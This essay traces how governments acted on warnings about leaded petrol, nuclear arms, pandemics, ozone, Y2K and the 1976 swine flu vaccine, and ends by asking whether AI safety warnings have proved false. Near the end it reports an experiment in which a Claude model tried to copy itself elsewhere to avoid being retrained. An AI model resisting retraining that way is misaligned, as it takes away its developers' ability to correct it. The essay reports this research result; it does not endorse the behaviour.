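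Needleman's study helped regulators defend and tighten existing limits. In January 1986 the EPA sharply cut the amount of lead permitted in petrol, and leaded petrol for road vehicles disappeared from the United States in the mid-1990s. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Other sources of lead, such as solder in food cans, were also disappearing, but blood levels closely followed the amount of lead in petrol.

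The first federal limit came half a century after Clark's letter, and the phase-out was completed more than seventy years after the letter. The harm is hard to measure exactly. Type Investigations (2000) reports a 1985 EPA estimate that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. *Late lessons from early warnings* quotes a calculation that the later gain in intelligence was worth $100 billion to $300 billion for each year's newborns in the United States. Some petrol stations around the world sold leaded fuel for cars until 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) attributes to leaded fuel millions of early deaths in adults and lost intelligence in millions of children.

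### The Franck Report

Physicists warned of a nuclear arms race before anyone had tested a nuclear weapon. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the warning to Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944, but neither accepted his advice to approach the Soviet Union early. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) gave the fullest version of the warning. Seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, finished it on 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first test.

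The Franck Report first rejected three ways the United States might protect itself without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail within a few years, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. The United States could not corner the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would not protect American cities, because an enemy who feared being outnumbered would be tempted to strike first. Without an agreement, the report warned, the arms race would be on "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration of the bomb. Other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

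They advised the United States not to use the bomb on Japan without warning. They preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, followed by an offer to give up the weapon if other countries did the same. If governments could agree on international control, a surprise attack on a Japanese city would destroy the trust an agreement needed. If they couldn't, using the bomb would start the arms race sooner than necessary.

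They also explained that an international board could maintain control by rationing uranium ore, so that no country had enough to make a bomb, or by keeping exact accounts of every pound mined. They insisted on inspection because no government would risk its existence by trusting another's signature.

By then the decision-makers had largely made up their minds. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised President Truman on the bomb, had concluded on 1 June that the military should use it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. *The Franck Report and Its Critics* recounts that the Chicago group wrote its report after the physicist Arthur Compton had told laboratory staff about those conclusions. Compton sent the report to Washington with a note of his objections. He thought that a demonstration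 might let the war drag on, and that a world that had never seen the bomb used would not understand what another war would mean. On 16 June Compton and three other leading physicists advised that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

Military censors later inked over parts of the report. The scientists had written that leaders should not leave the decision "to military tacticians alone", and the censors replaced this with a milder phrase about military tactics. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people.

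### The Baruch Plan and the race

Governments accepted the argument for international control soon after the war. The leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada endorsed it in November 1945, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to that commission that an international authority own or manage the world's uranium and every dangerous stage of production. The authority could send inspectors anywhere, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once this system was working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

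The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted the reverse order, in which governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, which were all American, and then negotiate about inspection. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while its rival still had the only bombs and the knowledge of how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs with no way to check whether anyone was secretly making them. In July, during the talks, the American navy tested two bombs in the Pacific. At the end of the year ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which ended any realistic hope of an agreement.

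Franck and colleagues had written that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could stand in the way. A simple model shows how a lack of trust alone can prevent an agreement. Suppose each government values mutual disarmament at 4, being the only armed side at 3, both sides being armed at 2, and being the only disarmed side at 0. If it thinks the other side will keep an agreement with probability *p*, disarming is worth 4*p* on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Disarming is better only if *p* is above two thirds. So two governments that prefer mutual disarmament to every other outcome will still race if each thinks the other has an even chance of cheating. Inspection helps by raising *p*.

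The model also shows what Franck and colleagues may have got wrong. If a government values being the only armed side at 5 instead of 3, arming is the better choice for every value of *p*, however much it trusts the other side. In August 1945 Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and spies had already given him the design of the American one. Many historians doubt that he would have accepted any plan with real inspection. Some American officials were also reluctant to give up their monopoly.

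The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, about four years after Hiroshima. This strengthened the case in Washington for a bigger weapon. A panel of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, reportedly after asking his advisers little except whether the Russians could build one too.

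Partial controls came later. A 1963 treaty moved most nuclear tests underground, 18 years after the Franck Report. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles followed in 1972. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads by the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now, but the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. Vaynman (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that the questions of 1945 were still unresolved sixty years later. That understates what the treaties achieved a little. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and there are nine today.

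The historian Wellerstein (2012) calls the report a classic of the nuclear age, but only some of its forecasts were right. The forecast of four years was excellent. The forecast that others would draw level in eight to ten years was wrong, since in 1955 the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The scientists also badly underestimated the weapons. They thought a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might exist in ten years, but the one that destroyed Nagasaki two months later was about that strong, and in 1954 the United States tested one 750 times stronger. They thought an arms race was likely to lead to nuclear war, which has not happened in 81 years. Nobody can say how much of that is due to deterrence and how much to luck, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came close to ending in nuclear war. The warning about an arms race therefore proved correct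 and went unheeded, but the forecast of war remains unsettled.

### Pandemics

Governments did act on warnings about pandemics for a while. In November 2005, as bird flu spread in Asia, President George W. Bush warned that it would be too late to prepare once a pandemic had appeared, and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. His health department estimated that an influenza pandemic like that of 1918 could kill 1.9 million Americans. Congress provided about $6 billion, and the government bought vaccines, antiviral drugs and roughly 100 million N95 masks.

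During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the national stockpile sent out about 85 million of those respirators. Experts advised the government to replace them, but successive administrations and Congresses did not. Early in 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable ones, well under 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic could require.

Shortly before COVID-19, in September 2019, an expert panel set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, warned that a fast-moving respiratory virus could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. It called on heads of government to commit money and take charge of preparation. It also described a cycle of panic and neglect, in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak and forget about it afterwards.

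The other was Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran in August 2019 with 19 federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists catch a new influenza virus in China and carry it home, and US doctors first detect it in Chicago. The exercise began on the 47th day of the US outbreak, when the forecast was 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths nationwide.

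HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) found that the department was supposed to lead the response but had neither the power to assign tasks to other departments nor the money to pay them. The main federal disaster fund would probably not be available, because the law on disasters did not mention pandemics. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a dangerous new strain appeared, and any delay would let other countries buy the masks and drugs first. The report also found that American factories could make too little of almost everything the country would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks, and that state officials did not know how to ask Washington for supplies.

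HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) is dated October. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 30 December, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons.

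Much of what the exercise had simulated then happened. Congress passed its first emergency funding, $8.3 billion, on 5 March 2020, more than nine weeks after the agency had heard of the virus. HHS led the response until mid-March, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over. States bid against one another, and against Washington, for masks. Some nurses wore bin bags as gowns. About 350,000 Americans died of COVID-19 that year, and more than a million had died by mid-2022. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, including indirect ones.

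The Senate committee's Democratic majority blamed the Trump administration for an early response too weak for the crisis, and also blamed decades of poor planning. Better stockpiles would not have prevented most of the deaths. In October 2019 a widely reported index of health security ranked the United States first and Britain second, yet both went on to have far higher Covid death rates than South Korea or New Zealand. Plans and laboratories helped little when leaders were slow to use them. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021), an audit by Congress's watchdog, notes that the main federal agencies had developed a range of plans for biological emergencies.

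Research was one kind of preparation that worked very well. Years of publicly funded work on related coronaviruses and messenger RNA helped companies produce an authorised vaccine within a year. Researchers had continued this work between outbreaks, but nobody had kept restocking the mask warehouses.

### Why the money stopped

Pandemic stockpiles ran down even though no industry lobbied against them and hardly anyone denied that a pandemic would come. Part of the reason is that a pandemic is unlikely in any one term of office. Influenza pandemics struck in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or in roughly 4% of the years in that period. At that rate, the chance of one within a president's four-year term is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%, so an official who lets the stockpile run down has about an 85% chance of leaving office before a pandemic exposes the shortage. Over 30 years the chance of a pandemic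 is about 71%, so the country will probably suffer from the neglect.

Masks expire after about five years, so a government has to keep buying them to maintain a stockpile. If no pandemic comes, the minister who bought them has to justify spending money on masks that expired unused, and if one does come, a successor gets the credit. Hospitals also kept few spare masks, because storage costs money and suppliers could normally deliver within days.

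Emergency money arrives when the public is frightened and stops when the fear passes. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* reports that Congress provided $5.4 billion for Ebola only after the 2014 epidemic had begun. Such payments are one-off, whereas a stockpile needs a modest sum every year. The US medical stockpile did get about half a billion dollars a year in the 2010s, but for much of the decade nearly half of it went on anthrax vaccine from a single company. Commercial interests therefore played some part, since that company lobbied hard for its share of the budget and nobody lobbied as hard for cheap masks.

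### Where heeding stopped, and what officials had reason to doubt

| Case | First detailed warning described here | Measure that came too late or lapsed | Delay | Furthest degree of heeding before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Clark, October 1922 | Public research and a limit on lead | 51 years to the first federal limit | Accepted as a possible danger in 1926; a sales halt lasted under a year |
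| Nuclear arms | Franck and colleagues, June 1945 | International control with inspection | 18 years to the first partial treaty | Promised in 1945 and 1946 |
| Pandemics | US government, November 2005 | Stocks, money and clear authority | About 10 years without replacement masks | In practice from 2006, then lapsed |

The first volume of the European Environment Agency's case studies separates harms that nobody could have foreseen from harms that followed when officials ignored clear warnings. A case can be a mixture of the two, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight bias are a reason to look hard for the doubts that officials had at the time.

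In 1925 there were serious reasons to doubt that leaded petrol endangered the public. The factory workers had handled concentrated additive, while the petrol drivers used contained a few grams of it per gallon. Leaded petrol had been on sale for 27 months without a confirmed case of poisoning among the public. Mielke points out that before the 1940s nobody could measure lead in small enough amounts to study its effects on health and the environment. The committee also relied on an Ethyl test in which most of the lead seemed to stay in the engine, and independent researchers did not measure the far higher levels in city air until the 1960s. Even Henderson gave some bad warnings along with the good ones. He told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could send passers-by mad, which never happened. Most of the health experts at the conference opposed a ban without stronger evidence.

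These doubts are a fair defence of the decision to let sales resume in 1926, but not of what followed. The committee had said that its study was too short to settle the question and had asked for another. Further research would have cost the public very little, banned nothing, and made sense whether or not lead was dangerous, but the government left it to Ethyl. By the late 1960s, Ethyl was the source of most of the doubts.

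In the case of nuclear arms, officials in June 1945 had a war to end, an untested weapon and no assurance that a demonstration would work. Forecasts of how long the American monopoly would last also varied widely. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. As late as July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb eight weeks later. Franck's forecast of four years looks obvious in hindsight, but at the time it was one estimate among several.

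Officials were less uncertain about whether a race would follow. Many expected one and proposed the Baruch Plan to avoid it. Their response went no further than a promise because no government could carry it out alone, and a better forecast would not have changed that. But it might have made the Americans more willing to bargain, since they would have known their monopoly had only three years left.

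Of the three sets of warnings, those about pandemics left the least doubt about the danger, though there was some about its form. Planners prepared for influenza, so the antiviral drugs they had stored were useless against a coronavirus. Swine flu had turned out milder than officials feared, which made the next alarm easier to discount. Health officials also had to weigh pandemics against smallpox, anthrax, hurricanes and opioid deaths, all of which had advocates and some of which were already killing people. The final report on the Crimson Contagion exercise appeared in January 2020, so it is unfair to blame anyone for not rebuilding American mask production in response to it.

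The failure to restock masks is much harder to excuse. Doctors and nurses need masks against any disease that spreads through the air, so officials did not need to know which virus would come. Officials knew how many masks they had sent out in 2009, and they had ten years to buy more.

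## What happened when warnings were heeded, or were wrong?

Governments acted on the warning about the ozone layer while scientists were still arguing over whether it was true. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that a family of industrial chemicals would destroy some of it. These chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), are cheap and non-toxic and do not burn, so manufacturers put them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. The argument had four steps:

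1. CFCs react with almost nothing and rain does not wash them out, so they stay in the air for decades.
2. They drift up to a height of 20 to 40 kilometres, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break chlorine atoms off them.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
4. The chlorine monoxide then meets a loose oxygen atom, and the two oxygen atoms pair up (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). This frees the chlorine atom to attack more ozone, so a single atom can destroy a great many molecules.

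Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone when Molina and Rowland calculated that, if factories kept producing CFCs at the 1972 rate, the amount in the air would level off at 10 to 30 times its level at the time. The damage would keep growing for a while after production stopped, because the gas takes years to rise. They acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases, and that scientists knew almost nothing about how chlorine might react on the surface of particles.

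This warning met all four conditions for foresight. Molina and Rowland knew the chemistry, gave a mechanism and a timescale, and asked for something specific, a boycott and ban of CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. They told reporters that even a 10% loss of ozone could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018).

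### The first bans on CFCs

Manufacturers fought back with full-page newspaper advertisements, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. DuPont, which owned more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, told Congress that waiting two or three years for better evidence would be safe. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997, *There's Money in the Air*).

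Shoppers and a few companies moved faster than Congress. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and in 1975 the consumer-goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. Other companies followed, partly because the alternatives were cheaper. The National Academy of Sciences upheld the theory in 1976, according to a Clinton White House account. By the time federal agencies banned CFCs as spray propellants in March 1978, almost every American company had already switched. Canada, Norway and Sweden passed similar bans. In 1980 the European Community agreed only to cut its use of CFCs in sprays by 30%. European companies told their governments that no alternatives existed, while selling CFC-free sprays in the United States.

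After that, progress stopped for about five years. In 1980 the EPA proposed extending the rules to refrigerators and other uses, relying on a forecast that CFCs would eventually destroy 16% of the ozone layer. Two years later the National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. Public interest faded, the Reagan administration had little interest in regulating, and DuPont stopped paying for research into substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growth in the use of CFCs for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in their use in sprays.

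### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result was so strange. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, writes in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that American and Japanese satellites had passed over the same area without raising an alarm because their computers rejected readings far below what the models allowed.

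Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect, and then the ozone collapsed when chlorine passed 2 parts per billion. The models had predicted a slow, even decline. The cause lay in the gap that Molina and Rowland had admitted. Burgess (2015) explains in *Benchmarks* that ice in the clouds of the polar stratosphere provides a surface for the destructive reactions.

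Nobody had established this when governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Benedick writes that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live, and that models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. He adds that the few measurements of ultraviolet light at ground level showed a decrease, and that most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

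The governments nevertheless agreed to halve production of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in firefighting, in 1992 (EPA, *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)*, 1993). About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst loss of ozone so far. In March 1988 an international panel confirmed that CFCs had caused the hole and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and much of Asia. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments then agreed to phase them out and extended the treaty from 8 chemicals to more than 90.

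So governments agreed to the first half of the cut based on a theory, and to the second half after the theory was proven. They could move quickly because the treaty had expert panels review the evidence regularly and then let the parties tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty.

According to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) news release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010.

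### Why governments could agree on ozone

From the start, knowing the mechanism let legislators identify which chemical to restrict and act on sprays before anyone had detected any damage. Cheap substitutes mattered just as much, since the 1978 ban cost consumers almost nothing. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had found several alternatives, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while the existing CFCs remained legal.

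A global limit changed that calculation for DuPont. The American spray ban had left the industry with too many factories, and the price of CFCs, after inflation, had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and they were hard to make, which favoured large companies with good laboratories. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that DuPont backed international rules in 1986 largely because it expected to profit from them, and because it thought strict American rules were coming anyway. DuPont also had a scientific reason, since its own scientists had found that growing production would significantly reduce ozone.

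Having few producers made bargaining easier but did not guarantee agreement. The European Community was the main opponent of strong limits, although its officials could read the same scientific papers as American ones, so scientific uncertainty does not easily explain the difference between the two sides. European producers had kept their spray market and had more to lose. Company executives sat on the Community's official delegations, and Benedick's team once came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

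The ozone hole supplied the public pressure, partly because the word "hole" frightened people in a way that a declining trend had not, even though scientists still disagreed about what caused it. Trade rules then made it costly to stay out of the treaty, because members would stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined. Poorer countries had less reason to sign. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone depletion was a "rich man's problem" with a rich man's solution. In 1990 the parties set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

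Ozone is the best-known case of a heeded warning, but governments took thirteen years after the *Nature* paper to agree on a treaty, and the ozone hole formed in the meantime. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the result to "good fortune rather than good judgement". If chlorine had begun to destroy ozone over cities at the same concentration as over Antarctica, a treaty in 1987 would have come too late to prevent serious harm.

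### The year-2000 bug

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, such programs would read "00" as 1900 and calculate the age of a person born in 1965 as 00 − 65, or minus 65. The American programmer Bob Bemer warned of this in print in 1971, but most managers noticed only after 1993, when the consultant Peter de Jager published an article in *Computerworld* called "Doomsday 2000". The warning was unusually precise because it came with an exact date. Programmers also knew how to repair the fault, either by storing four digits or by having programs treat low numbers as years in the 2000s.

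The Y2K repairs were expensive because programmers around the world had to find the dates in hundreds of billions of lines of old code. Estimates of worldwide spending usually start at about $300 billion. The United States spent roughly $100 billion of that, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. A centre with United Nations support tracked how ready each country was. Over the New Year, Russian officers joined Americans at an air base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data in case a computer falsely reported an attack.

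Then very little went wrong. For some hours, American intelligence could not use a system that processed satellite images. An alarm sounded at a Japanese nuclear plant, slot machines stopped at racetracks in Delaware, and a few ticket machines failed on Australian buses. The most serious known harm was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two ended their pregnancies as a result. Four women who had been told they were at low risk gave birth to children with the condition.

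Sceptics, including the Australian economist John Quiggin, have pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea started late and spent much less, yet had no more trouble than the United States. Many small businesses and schools did almost nothing and were fine. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries depended less on old computers and bought software that American suppliers had already repaired. They also point to faults engineers found in testing, such as payment systems that would have rejected every card expiring in 2000 or later.

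Some of the money spent on Y2K was probably needed and some was probably wasted. Banks, power companies and governments needed the repairs to their main systems. But much of the search for faulty chips in lifts and factory equipment found very little, and some companies used the deadline to get new computers they wanted anyway. Nobody has separated the two kinds of spending well enough to say how much was wasted.

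The dispute is hard to settle because a disaster that people prevent looks the same as one that was never coming. Suppose an observer thinks there was a 50% chance that the bug would have caused a disaster without repairs, and that the repairs had a 95% chance of preventing it. A quiet New Year was then 95% likely if the danger was real and certain if it was not, so it should lower the observer's estimate of the danger only from 50% to about 49%. In a country that repaired nothing, a real danger would have left perhaps a 10% chance of a quiet New Year, so a quiet night there should lower the estimate to about 9%. The sceptics' evidence about Italy is therefore much stronger than evidence from uneventful nights in New York, and the defenders have to show that Italy was protected in some other way.

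Most people instead remember the cost of the Y2K repairs and the lack of news on 1 January 2000, but cannot picture the failures that programmers had prevented two years earlier. The ozone treaty mostly avoided this problem because the hole had already formed and scientists could measure chlorine in the air.

### Swine flu in 1976

In late January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix, a US Army base in New Jersey, fell ill with influenza, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. In scientists' experience, a new strain usually appeared in a few people at the end of one winter and caused an epidemic the next. Some also believed that major epidemics came every 11 years, although the last three had come in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which would put the next in 1979, not 1977.

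*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 *Late lessons* volume, describes what followed. In March, most members of a committee of vaccine experts advising the government wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control, thought distribution would then take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the big outbreaks began.

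President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million on 24 March. He later said that he "would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it". Congress approved the money with little debate. Two later studies suggested that the virus was mild, but the programme went ahead. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom had minor symptoms, and an American study of monkeys had similar results.

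Doctors and nurses vaccinated about 40 million of the country's 200 million people. In December the government suspended the campaign after reports that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By the middle of that month officials knew of 107 cases and six deaths. The illness had struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. Later studies estimated about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be around 400 people. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

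Costs kept rising after the vaccinations stopped. More than 4,100 people sued, and the government paid $83 million in compensation. The compensation and legal costs roughly doubled the price of the programme, to about $225 million. The next administration dismissed Sencer.

It is still not clear that the decision was wrong. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of such a loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile when the chance of a pandemic was above 3.5% (135 ÷ 3,900). At the final price of $225 million, and with a vaccine that prevented only half of the loss, the chance would have had to exceed about 12%. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated at the next administration's request, found that the experts' private estimates ranged from 2% to 20% and that the experts had not shared them with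 one another. If they had, they might at least have seen how close the decision was.

This calculation supports making the vaccine more strongly than it supports injecting people before a second outbreak had appeared. Storing the vaccine would have cost nearly as much as injecting it and spared people the side effects. But if the virus had returned in October, people would have died because of the delay. Hansen and Tickner fairly fault the officials more for discouraging dissent than for the choice itself.

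### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution have long argued that governments often regulate harmless things. To test this, Hansen and Tickner searched books and articles for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, which gave them 88 alleged cases. They counted a case as a genuine false positive only if regulators had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose it. They relied first on international expert panels, then on national ones, and on individual studies only if no panel had reviewed the case. An earlier version of the work, *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), reached the same result.

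| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved: the evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which may cause cancer but prevent botulism |
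| Genuine false positive | 4 | Swine flu |

Besides swine flu, the genuine false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener, because it gave rats bladder cancer. Scientists later found that it does so through a process that does not seem to occur in people. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to sell bacon preserved by radiation, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving young. According to one passage of the chapter, they approved no further uses for about twenty years from the late 1960s, but the chapter also dates some new approvals to the early 1980s. A World Health Organization review in 1981 found irradiated food safe at normal doses. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to ruin the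 harvest again. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is no reason to avoid precaution. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, that most accusations of needless regulation turn out to be wrong when checked. The accusations even cover ozone depletion and global warming, both of which they class as real. They suspect that companies encouraged some of the accusations to cast doubt on inconvenient science, much as Ethyl did with leaded petrol.

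The figure of four in 88 is a poor guide to how often warnings are wrong, partly because Hansen and Tickner count only alarms that led to regulation. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm that frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children, but they leave it out because no government restricted the vaccine.

They also set a standard for proving something harmless that is very hard to meet. When they wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". If all 32 unresolved cases turned out to be harmless, there would be 36 false positives instead of four. Among the regulated risks on which the science had settled, 28 were real and four were not, so one alarm in eight was false.

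The economist and risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, thinks the count of real risks is too high because the 2007 paper includes uncertain ones, such as those where nobody has identified a safe dose or where a study found a statistical association that may not be causal. The list gives him some support, since it describes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators consider safe for most people, as a real risk. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they believe there would still be few genuine false positives.

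The largest problem is that the 88 cases are all accusations of error, most of them from four books, and all concern health or the environment. They leave out warnings that nobody has complained about, as well as warnings about wars, bank failures and computers. The review therefore cannot give the share of all warnings that prove right. It also does not support its claim that false positives are rare compared with neglected dangers, because it did not count neglected dangers in the same way.

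They also say that governments soon notice false positives. The government did recognise swine flu as a false alarm within a year, but the warning label on saccharin lasted until 2000.

### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf?

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity would end the world. In the same discussion, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had "a crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world did not end.

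Guo's history is weak, because there is no sign that experts expected trains or electricity to wipe out humanity. Some Victorian doctors did believe that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and some railways had rules that put "insane persons" in separate carriages. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a machine for smashing particles together, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly agreed that it could not.

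The atomic bomb would have been a better example for Guo. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose heat too fast to spread, and went ahead with the test in 1945. So experts can raise a false alarm about the end of the world. They could rule this one out by calculation because they understood the physics, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

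Roose's complaint is about the warners' own record, so it has to rest on warnings that failed. Critics most often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to write fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The warning was early, since the flood of machine-written spam arrived a few years later with better models. The caution looks silly now because GPT-2 is weak by today's standards, but OpenAI had not said that the model might kill anyone, and the delay did little harm.

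A stronger example comes from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit. In 2023 it proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations, because it thought they could threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. Meta had already released Llama 2, a model above the lower limit, for anyone to download, and no catastrophe followed. The Future Society misjudged where the danger began, though it had not predicted a catastrophe. A government that adopted the limit would have placed a heavy burden on harmless models.

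Some campaigners exaggerate more plainly. In December 2024, researchers reported that a Claude model sometimes tried to copy itself elsewhere after they led it to believe that its developers would retrain it to be less ethical. A popular account on X presented this as a sign that its readers might soon be dead, without mentioning that the researchers had set up the situation.

It is much harder to find a prominent warner who predicted a catastrophe by a date that has since passed. I. J. Good's forecast that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century was wrong, but it was not a forecast of catastrophe. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. That year's open letter calling for a pause gave no date. A critic may fairly reply that a warning without a date cannot be disproved, so not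 having been disproved is no evidence that it is right.

The letter allows one real test, because hardly anyone acted on it. Companies went on to train models far more powerful than GPT-4, and more than three years later there has been no catastrophe. As with the countries that did little about the year-2000 bug, precautions can't explain the quiet outcome, so it counts against anyone who thought in 2023 that the next generation or two of models would probably be disastrous. It is much weaker evidence about systems that can do AI research by themselves, which are what Christiano and Hubinger fear. Some warnings about lesser harms have come true. In 2018, researchers forecast that automated hacking would arrive within about five years. It took longer, but the break-ins of 2026 showed that they were right about the danger.

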